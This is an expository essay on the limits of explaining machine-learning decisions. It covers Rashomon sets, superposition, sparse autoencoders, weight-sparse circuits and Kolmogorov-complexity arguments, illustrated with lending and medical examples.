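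Four models also give only a rough idea of the full range. Finding it requires searching the whole Rashomon set. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, note that just ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> trees of depth four. They therefore sample from the set, starting from one trained model and transforming its inputs. A sample can miss the extremes, so the true range may be wider than the sample shows. For small decision trees, a program called TreeFARMS can avoid this by finding every tree in the set.

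The choice of model can matter a great deal to an applicant. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, reports that a change that would reverse one model's decision often fails to reverse that of an equally good model. A refused applicant might pay down her card balances because the lender's logistic regression counted them against her, then find that the lender now uses a model that ignores them.

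### What a successful search proves

If a readable model is as accurate as a large classifier, the task has a simple solution, but the large classifier may have used a different one. Equally accurate models can disagree about many applicants, and even when they agree, their reasons may differ. For example, the boosted trees might refuse an applicant mainly because of her external risk estimate, while the seven-leaf tree refuses her for another reason.

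The analyst could instead train a small model to imitate the classifier's decisions, but Rudin and colleagues warn that this usually involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Repayment is noisy, whereas a finished classifier always gives the same answer for the same input. Imitating it is therefore a noise-free task, and the small model also has to reproduce any accidents of the training data that the classifier has learned. A small model can thus predict repayment as well as the large one and still predict the large one's decisions poorly.

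So the lender would do better to replace its classifier than to use the small model to explain it. The path through the tree is then the actual reason for each new decision. Past decisions are still unexplained, although the lender now knows that most of them didn't need a complicated rule.

An average error rate can also hide the decisions that puzzle people. On Breiman's 699 breast cancer cases, the error rates correspond to about 20 mistakes by the forest and 41 by the single tree, so the forest must have been right in at least 21 cases that the tree got wrong. If a doctor asks about one of those cases, the tree can't be used to explain the correct answer. Ganesh and colleagues propose a stricter kind of Rashomon set, whose models must perform similarly on every measure in a chosen list. A hospital could include accuracy on rare or borderline cases in that list, along with the overall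 average.

### What a failed search proves

When no readable model comes close to the black box's accuracy, the task may need a complicated rule, or the search may have been poor. CART's record shows how easily researchers can mistake one for the other. TreeFARMS gives stronger evidence, because it lists all the good trees under a given penalty for size. If none of them is both small and nearly as accurate as the black box, the analyst knows that no small tree using those features can come close, at least on her training data.

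She might still succeed with another form of model. A scorecard can compute the earlier majority rule, which requires at least 51 of 101 inputs to be 1, by giving each input one point. A decision tree that computes it exactly needs at least 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> leaves. This is because a path that approves a case with exactly 51 ones must have checked all 51 of them, so it can't also approve a different case with exactly 51 ones. Each such case therefore needs its own leaf. An analyst who tried only trees would wrongly conclude that the rule was too complicated for any simple model.

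The choice of features can also keep a simple model from matching a complex one. Suppose a health risk depends on whether a person's body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared, exceeds 30. A tree that can only test weight and height separately needs many conditions to approximate the curved boundary. If the analyst adds the index as a feature, one condition is enough. Image recognition may have a much larger version of this problem, because a short description of a chair would mention legs and a seat, but the classifier's inputs are pixels.

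If an analyst fails to find a simpler model that decides as well, the task may be intrinsically hard. This evidence gets stronger as she tries more forms of model and more ways of describing the inputs. She can never try them all, so only a mathematical lower bound could rule out a short solution altogether.

### What is an intelligible feature worth?

Sometimes the readable model performs only slightly worse, and someone has to decide whether the difference matters. For example, a classifier might look for cancerous cells in microscope images. Protein cluster A identifies them with an AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen cancerous cell scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one) of 0.99, and cluster B with an AUC of 0.989. The two clusters appear together in 99.9999% of the cancerous cells that the classifier detects. Cluster B is big, dark and ugly, and looks like cancer, while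 cluster A looks normal even to an expert. Should the hospital make the classifier rely on B?

One argument against doing so is that it would make the classifier worse just to satisfy human intuition. Anyone who accepts this argument should also hesitate to give up an unknown amount of accuracy for other kinds of explainability. But we can already explain a decision based on A briefly, by saying that the cell contains cluster A. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the rule is nonintuitive, not inscrutable. We don't yet know why A indicates cancer, but more research could explain this without any change to the classifier.

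If the classifier only checks whether a cluster is present, its AUC is (1 + s − f)/2, where s is the share of cancerous cells with the cluster and f is the share of healthy cells with it. Since A and B appear in practically the same cancerous cells, s is the same for both, and a difference of 0.001 in AUC means a difference of 0.002 in f. Using B instead of A would therefore cause two more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy cells and miss practically no additional cancerous cells.

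Whether B's slightly lower accuracy is acceptable depends on what people do with the explanation. If pathologists can check B by eye and so catch more than two false alarms per 1,000 healthy cells that they would have missed with A, the hospital's final diagnoses will be more accurate with B. Rudin describes such a benefit from her work on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression on the very noisy records. Because power engineers could understand the logistic models, their comments helped her team find problems in the data and refine the task, and she credits this with making the predictions more accurate overall.

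The engineers knew things about the power grid that were not in the data. A pathologist's impression that B looks cancerous is similarly useful only if it reflects experience of which cells turn out to be cancerous. If B merely looks nasty, patients would face extra false alarms with no benefit, and the hospital should keep A.

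## Can entanglement inside a neural network be undone?

Replacing a classifier with a readable model leaves the original classifier's decisions unexplained. Explaining them requires working out what the network itself did, which can be hard even when the task is simple. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to reconstruct a network's procedure from its weights and its activations, the numbers that its units output.

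One likely obstacle is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. A concept is any property of the input that the network represents, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. Researchers often call these concepts features too, but they are represented inside the network and are not its inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations across several units. A network can have more of these patterns than units if the patterns overlap.

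### Three concepts in two units

Suppose a network has two units for three concepts, A, B and C. Elhage and colleagues find that if the concepts are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

| Concepts present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
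| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The next layer computes a reading for each concept by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adding the results. When only B is present, this gives 1 for B but −0.5 for both A and C. The network removes these unwanted values, called *interference*, by replacing negative readings with zero. It can therefore read any concept that appears alone perfectly. When two concepts are present, however, each has a reading of 0.5, and when all three are present, every reading is zero, just as when none are.

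The arrangement works well only if concepts rarely coincide. If each of three concepts is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more will coincide in about 0.03% of inputs. If each is present in half of inputs, two or more will coincide half the time. Elhage and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained small networks to store five concepts in two units. When every concept was always present, the network stored only the two most important. It stored four when each concept was present 20% of the time, and all five when each was present 10% of the time.

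Larger layers have room for many more concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. But the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that for a single linear readout to work for every combination of concepts, the number of units must grow nearly with the square of the number of concepts present at once. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

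### Why one unit or weight means little

In the triangle, neither unit represents a single concept. An activation of −0.5 in unit 1 could mean B or C, and an activation of 0.87 in unit 2 could mean B alone or A and B together.

The weights are just as misleading, even when the rule is simple. Suppose a classifier flags an input if B is present, using a score that weights unit 1 by −0.5 and unit 2 by 0.87. To find out what the second weight does, an analyst sets it to zero. The score for an input with B falls from 1 to 0.25, while the score for an input with C rises from −0.5 to 0.25. Because the two scores are now equal, the analyst might conclude that the weight has something to do with C, even though the rule depends only on B.

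Units can be hard to read even without superposition. If a layer passes its activations on unchanged, an engineer can mix them in any reversible way and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the mixing. Each unit then represents something different, but every output stays the same. An analyst who knows the right coordinates can reverse this mixing completely, but she can't fully recover three concepts from two units, because some different combinations of the concepts produce the same activations. Correlation causes a similar loss. When two concepts always occurred together and there was room for only one, the toy networks stored their sum, and no analysis of the activations could then separate them.

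### Addition on a circle

Entanglement is easier to study in networks trained on a known rule, because a complicated task can't be what makes them hard to explain. In the best-known case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. The network is a classifier with 113 classes. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it answered almost all the others correctly.

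The network has more than 200,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues found that it converts each number into angles on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For numbers a and b, it gives each candidate answer c a score that is approximately a weighted sum of five terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

If c is correct, every cosine equals 1. With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2. A single slow wave, with k = 1, would separate them much less clearly, because the next number would score 99.8% as much as the correct one.

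This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with the formula's values slightly improved the predictions. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. These results make it unlikely that the formula fits only by coincidence.

### Multiplication in the wrong order

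Multiplication with remainders seemed a harder case. Earlier researchers looked for similar waves in networks trained on it and found that the networks used every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that these researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order.

Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3 after division by 113. For example, 9 is 3<sup>2</sup>, 27 is 3<sup>3</sup>, and their product leaves a remainder of 17, which is also the remainder of 3<sup>5</sup>. If we label each number by its exponent, multiplication becomes addition, in this case 2 + 3 = 5. Nguyen trained a network like Nanda's on multiplication and analysed it in both orders:

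| Measure | Ordinary order | Ordered by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Units that respond mainly to one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The network was the same in both analyses, so its apparent complexity came from the analyst's choice of coordinates. Nguyen does not report removing the four frequencies to see whether the network fails, so the evidence is weaker than it is for addition. The relabelling also came from knowing the algebra of the task, and a lender has no comparable theory of repayment.

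Networks can also learn the same function in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work on addition in which simpler networks, without a transformer's attention layers, used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. For 113 numbers that would be 56, whereas Nanda's transformer used five. So the length of an explanation depends partly on which network the researchers trained.

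### Tiny networks without a full explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published much smaller networks that are still difficult to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
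|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Full |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC requires an explanation to predict the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running the network on examples. The explanation also can't rely on more unexplained coincidences in the weights than training would have produced. For the ten-weight network, ARC met this standard by dividing the possible inputs into six regions and checking each one. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the method fails for the largest of the three networks.

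ARC worked out roughly what five of that network's 16 hidden units do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number when one position is left out. This method makes sense because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used the idea to build by hand a 22-unit network that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections that ARC could not match to the handmade design.

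The task takes one sentence to state, so it can't be what makes this network hard to explain. The learned function may contribute to the difficulty, because the network gets 4.7% of lists wrong and a full explanation has to account for those errors too. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still described such networks as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

### Accurate networks that missed the rule

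A network can also be almost perfectly accurate without having learned the rule that generated its data. *The XAI paradox* (Steging, Schomaker and Verheij, 2019) describes an earlier experiment with invented applicants for a welfare benefit. To qualify, applicants had to meet six conditions, including a minimum age of 60 for women and 65 for men. Neural networks classified about 99% of new applicants correctly. The researcher then tested each condition separately, using applicants who met the other five, and found that the networks had not learned the age condition properly. They could still score well because an applicant who fails on age often fails another condition too.

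Steging and colleagues ran a larger test with artificial data in which the answer was "true" only if two conditions held. In one version, the number of 1s in one group of inputs had to be odd, and the number in another group had to equal a fixed value. The networks averaged 99.65% accuracy on ordinary test cases, but only 78.31% on cases that tested the fixed-value condition and 14.59% on those that tested the odd-number condition.

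The last figure is hard to believe. Half of the cases in that test met both conditions, and the networks got nearly all such cases right in the ordinary test. They should therefore have scored about 50% even if they had ignored the odd-number condition. The paper does not explain the difference. The welfare experiment is better evidence for the paper's general conclusion.

An analyst who tries to disentangle a network by looking only for the official age limits could fail to find them and blame entanglement, when in fact the network never learned them. If she finds a different rule, that rule may accurately describe how the network makes decisions.

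### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues suggest two main ways of dealing with superposition. An analyst can look for the overlapping directions in a trained network, or train a network with less overlap to begin with.

A *sparse autoencoder* is the usual tool for a finished network. The analyst runs the network on many inputs and records one layer's activations each time. She then trains a second network to reproduce them after passing them through a much wider hidden layer, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero. The training minimises

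(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the hidden activations),

where a larger λ allows fewer active units. Each hidden unit learns a direction. The analyst labels it by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and can then describe a decision as a short list of labelled concepts.

In the triangle, three hidden units could learn the directions for A, B and C. The pattern (−0.5, 0.87) fits B at strength 1, but it also fits A at 1, B at 2 and C at 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The strengths add up to 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours B alone. This choice is right only if concepts are usually rare, and the method still cannot distinguish equal amounts of all three from none.

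To measure how much of the network's behaviour the autoencoder has captured, the analyst replaces the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Suppose the network's average loss is normally 3, rises to 8 when she sets the layer's activations to zero, and is 3.25 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has then recovered (8 − 3.25)/(8 − 3) = 95% of the layer's effect on the loss. The 95% sounds better than it is because the baseline is a network with the layer's activations set to zero. The average may also hide large errors on rare decisions.

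### Criticisms of sparse autoencoders

Even a good reconstruction may not lead to a short explanation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) discusses attempts to build *circuits*, the sets of connected units that carry out a behaviour, from the concepts that autoencoders find. In one project, the circuits had thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections. Gao and colleagues also object that these methods hide complicated computations that researchers only partly understand, so the circuits may partly reflect the analyst's choice of concepts. They propose a different method themselves, but their objection seems fair.

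The connections between concepts are another problem. According to a page in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the internal workings of networks, even a perfect list of concepts would leave these connections in superposition. In the triangle, if one layer writes A and the next reads B, they have a connection of −0.5 even if A and B are unrelated. An analyst could easily mistake such *interference weights* for part of the network's procedure.

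*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary units in certain layers of language models are as sparse a basis for circuits as the autoencoders' concepts. If this holds widely, some of these networks are less entangled than the theory of superposition suggests, and an autoencoder may do little to shorten the account.

### Training with most weights at zero

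Gao and colleagues change the training itself. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many units. Gao adds in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that this is a straightforward way to ensure there are no interference weights.

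The researchers trained transformers on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the average loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss.

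One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes (units and the points where they read or write information) and 9 connections. An early layer computes two signals, one for whether a symbol is a quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

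Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages their signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the network close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete network did make this mistake when they tested it, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. An explanation that predicts unexpected mistakes is much more convincing than one that only fits the cases used to find it.

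Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger sparse networks can have both smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce or fully explain the most capable models.

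Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights in such networks have a readable role. A language model wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". The researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and, separately, only where it applied. A weight passed if the rule reliably accounted for most of its effect on new text. In two sparse networks, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary networks. Most of the remaining weights in the sparse networks still had no short description, although the rules could refer only to nearby words and so would have missed more abstract roles.

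### Can pruning invent a circuit?

A small circuit may not be the one the network uses. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the OpenAI experiments with simple English stories and mostly confirmed that sparse networks have smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit was more than 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 nodes for the corresponding task with real pronouns.

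In another test, the task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where the shortcut of choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also works. When both people had the same gender, the full network was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits used the shortcut, which the full network could not have been relying on.

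Drori attributes the problem to the search for circuits rather than to sparse training. Drori's version also set unused units to zero, whereas OpenAI had set them to their average values. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori says that averages might have made the circuits more faithful to the network, while adding about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task.

### What a shorter account shows

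If a new representation makes an accurate account of a network much shorter, even when the account includes the definition of the representation, then entanglement was at least part of the reason the old account was long. Without the definition, the length can be misleading. An analyst could add the concept "applicant the network approves" to her list and explain every approval in one line, but she would only have moved the complexity into the definition. Nguyen's relabelling avoids this problem because the number 3 is enough to define it. An autoencoder with a million concepts is harder to judge, since each concept may need its own explanation.

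The two methods are also used to study different networks. An autoencoder describes the network that made the decision, so it could help explain a past loan refusal if its reconstruction is accurate for that applicant. Weight-sparse training produces a new network, so a small circuit in it shows only that the behaviour doesn't need a complicated mechanism. A readable replacement for a lender's classifier has the same limitation.

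Gao and colleagues have tried to connect the two by training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with translations between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

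If the account stays long, the method may have failed, as it did for multiplication before Nguyen changed the order of the numbers. Alternatively, the network may have learned a complicated function for a simple task, or the task itself may be complicated. An analyst can partly check the method by training a similar network on a short rule she knows, then trying to recover that rule. If she fails, she can conclude little about lending from her failure with the lender's network. If she succeeds, the method becomes more credible, but the lender's network could still be entangled in a way her test network was not.

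Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

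## When is the task itself the obstacle?

A behaviour may be hard to describe in simple terms because of the task, or only because of the network that performs it. To tell these causes apart, we need a measure of description length that doesn't depend on how a network stores what it has learned. The standard choice is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function or prints a string.

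Suppose a network with a billion 16-bit weights computes exactly the one-line lending rule, which approves applicants whose income is at least three times the repayment. The weights take up 16 billion bits, but the program "income>=3*repayment" computes the same function in 19 characters, or 152 bits, so the function's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Redundant inputs hardly change this. If the lender stores income thirty times and the copies always agree, the program can read just one.

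The invariance theorem says that the choice of programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount. A program in one general-purpose language will run in another with a translator in front of it, so the shortest programs in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator. A translator of several thousand bits is negligible next to 16 billion bits but not next to 152 bits, so Kolmogorov complexity is reliable only for large differences.

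A short program may also be useless as an explanation. The chess endgame tablebase, the earlier example of a complex function, has low Kolmogorov complexity because a program of a few pages can generate it from the rules of chess by working backwards from every checkmate. No player could do that calculation at the board. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a low value doesn't guarantee an explanation that people can use, although a high value does rule out a short exact one.

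### A simple task and a complicated network

The function a network learns can be far more complex than its task. Suppose a one-line rule correctly decides who should get a loan, but clerks entered the wrong answer for a random 1,000 of 10,000 past applicants. A large network trained on these records might memorise all 10,000, including the errors, and follow the rule for everyone else.

Any program that computes this network's function must contain enough information to identify the 1,000 errors. There are about 2<sup>4,684</sup> ways to choose 1,000 records from 10,000, so the program almost certainly needs at least about 4,700 bits, roughly thirty times the length of the rule. The task is as simple as before, and the network's decisions on new applicants still have a one-line reason.

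### Can every decision be compressed?

Yampolskiy argues that a useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. He treats this as lossless compression, which means shortening a file so that a program can restore it exactly. We can write any model and its input as one string of bits, but no lossless method can shorten every string, because there are 2<sup>N</sup> strings of N bits and only 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 shorter ones. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible.

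The counting is correct, and it applies to most strings. Fewer than one in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. The same limit applies to a classifier written out as a full table of its answers. With twenty yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the table has one bit for each. Fewer than one in 500 of the possible tables has a program at least ten bits shorter than the table.

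But hardly any of these possible classifiers would be useful. If the answers followed no pattern, past cases would give no information about new ones. A classifier that had memorised the answers to half of all inputs would have to guess the rest, so its accuracy would be about 75%. A classifier that does much better than guessing on new cases must have found some regularity. Most of these functions are also too large to store. With 100 yes-or-no features, a typical function takes about 10<sup>30</sup> bits to specify, so a network with 16 billion bits of weights can't compute it. Any network that fits on a computer must therefore compute one of the tiny minority of functions with comparatively short programs.

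The counting argument shows that incompressible functions exist, but not that any useful classifier is among them. Useful classifiers could still be hard to explain, because the regularity they have learned might itself take millions of bits to describe.

Another problem with the argument is that a rule can be impossible to shorten without being too long to understand. The 152-bit rule may be close to incompressible, yet anyone can understand it. A sufficient reason can also explain one decision without reconstructing the whole model.

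Yampolskiy considers one solution, limiting an AI to decisions it knows it can explain, but objects that these would not be the best decisions available. The loss in decision quality was close to zero for the home equity data but may be substantial in image recognition.

### The least complexity for a given error

Most people would accept a slightly inaccurate explanation if it were much shorter. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalises this trade-off. An explanation is a function g that approximates the classifier f, and K(g) is its Kolmogorov complexity. For a permitted error δ, the least complexity is

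κ(δ) = the smallest K(g) among all functions g whose error is at most δ.

The error can be an average over the inputs that people expect to occur, or the worst error on any possible input.

The network that memorised 1,000 clerical errors shows how κ behaves. Suppose the explanation may use the list of past applicants for free, and we measure how often it disagrees with the network on them. A standard formula from information theory gives the approximate number of bits it needs in addition to the one-line rule:

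| Permitted disagreement on past applicants | Extra bits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 3,900 |
| 5% | 1,800 |
| 10% | 0 |

At 10%, the rule alone is enough, because it disagrees with the network only on the 1,000 errors.

The paper's main result, the *complexity gap theorem*, is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, g and f must give different answers for at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, because if g and f agreed on every input, the short program for g would also compute f. The theorem doesn't show how many inputs g and f disagree on, or whether any of those inputs matter.

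Rao also states that an explanation with no error must be as complex as the classifier, whether error is measured in the worst case or on average. This is true for worst-case error but not always for average error. If we average only over new applicants, the one-line rule matches the memorising network perfectly with about a thirtieth of its complexity, because an explanation doesn't have to include the classifier's complexity on inputs that never occur.

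The paper concludes that regulators cannot write rules that allow unlimited AI capabilities and also require explanations that are interpretable to humans and have negligible error. The proof assumes that unlimited capability allows unlimited Kolmogorov complexity, and it uses worst-case error. If an explanation gets a classifier's output wrong on even one of a trillion inputs, its worst-case error is already the largest possible. A regulator who cares how often an explanation fails could accept many explanations that this standard rejects.

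### Patternless and smooth functions

If a coin toss decides the answer for each input, even an approximate explanation has to be long. Rao's proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the full table of answers: any explanation that short will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. For twenty yes-or-no features, that limit is about 189,000 bits. Rao claims the same error rate for any explanation slightly shorter than the full table, which is too strong. A program that stores 60% of the table and answers 0 everywhere else would be wrong on only about 20% of inputs.

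Lenders' scores are usually smoother than this, since similar applicants get similar scores. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. We can describe the score by dividing the inputs into small cells and listing one value per cell. If L is ten times the permitted error, this takes 729 cells for three features and about 10<sup>170</sup> for 100 features.

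Rao proves that the exponent depends on the number of dimensions the real inputs occupy, which may be far smaller than the number of features when many features are redundant. If a lender's 100 features were all different measurements of three quantities, a description in terms of those quantities might need only hundreds of cells.

But the cell method gives only an upper limit on description length, and a score may have a much shorter description. Rao's second theorem requires only about d·log<sub>2</sub>(L/δ) bits for d features, or 332 bits in the 100-feature example, although Rao presents it as confirmation that explanations must grow exponentially with the number of features. The theorem also can't hold for every smooth score, because a score that is the same for everyone is smooth and has a very short description. A counting argument like Yampolskiy's shows that some smooth scores need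 exponentially long descriptions, but again it doesn't show that a lender's score is one of them.

For practical use, Rao estimates a network's complexity from the number and precision of its weights. This estimate is also a valid upper limit, but a later theorem assumes that such estimates are close to the true value. For the network that computes the 152-bit rule, the estimate would be about 16 billion bits, because it reflects the complexity of the encoding rather than of the function.

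### Why explaining one decision can be easier

A local explanation has to match the classifier only near one input. A global explanation also works locally, so the best local explanation of a given length has a worst-case error no larger than that of the best global one. Rao also claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood.

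The proof works for small neighbourhoods, where the score can't change by more than the permitted error. Suppose a lender's score changes by at most 0.01 for each €1,000 of income, and an error of 0.05 is acceptable. If everything else stays the same, one number is accurate enough for all incomes within €5,000 of the applicant's. However, the applicant learns only that people very similar to her get about the same score, not why they get it. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the neighbourhood into cells but doesn't count the bits needed to specify each cell's value.

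A sufficient reason is more informative because it describes a region of inputs that all get the same decision, and that region can be large even when the classifier is very complicated elsewhere. Local explanations can therefore help with a task that is hard overall. They don't help with the parity of twenty bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, because every sufficient reason has to list all twenty.

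### Prediction error plus explanation length

Rao compares an explanation with a model, whether or not the model is any good. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also take its performance into account. For an input x and the right output y, they prove that

−log<sub>2</sub> Q(y | x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y | x),

apart from a constant and a small logarithmic term. Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI assigns to y, so the first term measures prediction error. It is 0 bits if the AI is certain of the right output and 10 bits if the AI gives it a probability of 1/1,024. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and its average over inputs and outputs measures the complexity of the environment.

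The explanation has to be completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can use it to calculate, to any desired accuracy, the probability the AI gives to each possible output for that input.

The proof uses the explanation as part of a program. Anyone who knows the AI's probabilities can build a code that gives likely outputs short codewords, with about −log<sub>2</sub> Q(y | x) bits for y. The explanation and the codeword together are enough to produce y from x, and by definition no program can do that in fewer than C(y | x) bits.

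For example, suppose the right output is a text that no program shorter than 8,000 bits can produce from the prompt. If the AI gives this text a probability of 1/1,024, a completely faithful explanation needs nearly 8,000 bits, or about 1,140 characters at seven bits each. Suzuki and Wang conclude that an AI can't perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications.

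The inequality barely constrains explanations of an ordinary classifier's individual decisions. If a loan classifier can only output "approve" or "refuse", a program that prints the right one is always very short, so C(y | x) never exceeds a small constant. Even with 1,000 classes, naming the right one takes only about 10 bits. The inequality is a much stronger constraint for systems that write long texts or generate images.

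Suppose we treat the outcomes of 10,000 loans as one output. If the outcomes had no pattern, a classifier that predicted them all with certainty would need an explanation of about 10,000 bits. If they instead follow a one-line rule with random exceptions in 10% of cases, the shortest program for the outcomes takes about 4,700 bits plus the rule. A classifier that gives the rule's answer a probability of 90% each time has a total prediction error of about 4,700 bits, so its explanation needs to contain only the rule. Random exceptions lengthen the explanation only if the classifier memorises them.

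Suzuki and Wang also prove that a complicated environment doesn't always require a complicated model. In their construction, the true probabilities follow a simple formula except for two outputs, whose probabilities differ very slightly from it. One of these outputs takes many bits to describe, so an exact description of the environment must be long. An AI that uses the simple formula predicts almost as well as an exact model would, and it has a short, completely faithful explanation.

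The inequality doesn't apply to partly faithful explanations, which Suzuki and Wang leave for future work. They also acknowledge that nobody can realistically calculate C(y | x) for a complex environment. Their view that practical tasks are this complex is a hypothesis, based on how poorly computers wrote text before large language models. But this history could also mean that a short program exists and researchers hadn't found it.

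### Can anyone prove that no short account exists?

A short program proves that a function is simple, provided someone can check that the program computes the function, but there is no comparable way to prove that a function is complicated.

Suppose a program, the certifier, could examine any function and correctly report whether computing it requires a program of at least a million bits. We could then write a second program that goes through all functions with finite tables until the certifier reports that one does, and then computes that function. The second program needs only the certifier, the number one million and a few instructions, so if the certifier is 100,000 bits long, the second program is only slightly longer. But it computes a function that, according to the certifier, requires at least a million bits, so the certifier must be wrong.

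By the same argument, no certifier can verify complexities well above its own length. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin first applied this argument to mathematical proofs. A program can search through all the proofs that follow from a fixed set of axioms, so there is a level of complexity above which none of them can establish that a particular function is that complex. The counting argument shows that nearly all large functions exceed this level, but it doesn't identify one.

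Testing every shorter program doesn't solve the problem either. Some programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones. An analyst could set a time limit, which makes the question answerable in principle, but there are about 10<sup>46</sup> programs of 152 bits or fewer, too many to run. Statistical tests for patterns can't settle the question, because the digits of pi look random even though a short program can print any number of them.

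Knowing where a function came from can help. We could be confident that the memorising network needs at least 4,700 bits because we assumed that the errors fell on applicants at random. A researcher who plants random errors in training data has the same kind of knowledge. A lender doesn't, because nobody knows what process determines who repays.

### One sentence or a million leaves

Proofs of difficulty become possible if we restrict the form of the explanation, as in an exhaustive search of small decision trees. But the result then applies only to that form, and the parity of twenty bits shows how much this matters:

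| Language of explanation | Length for the parity of twenty bits |
|---|---|
| English | One sentence |
| Decision diagram whose branches can rejoin | 39 tests |
| List of if-then rules for the answer 1 | 524,288 rules with 20 conditions each |
| Decision tree | 1,048,576 leaves |
| One weighted total with a threshold | Impossible |

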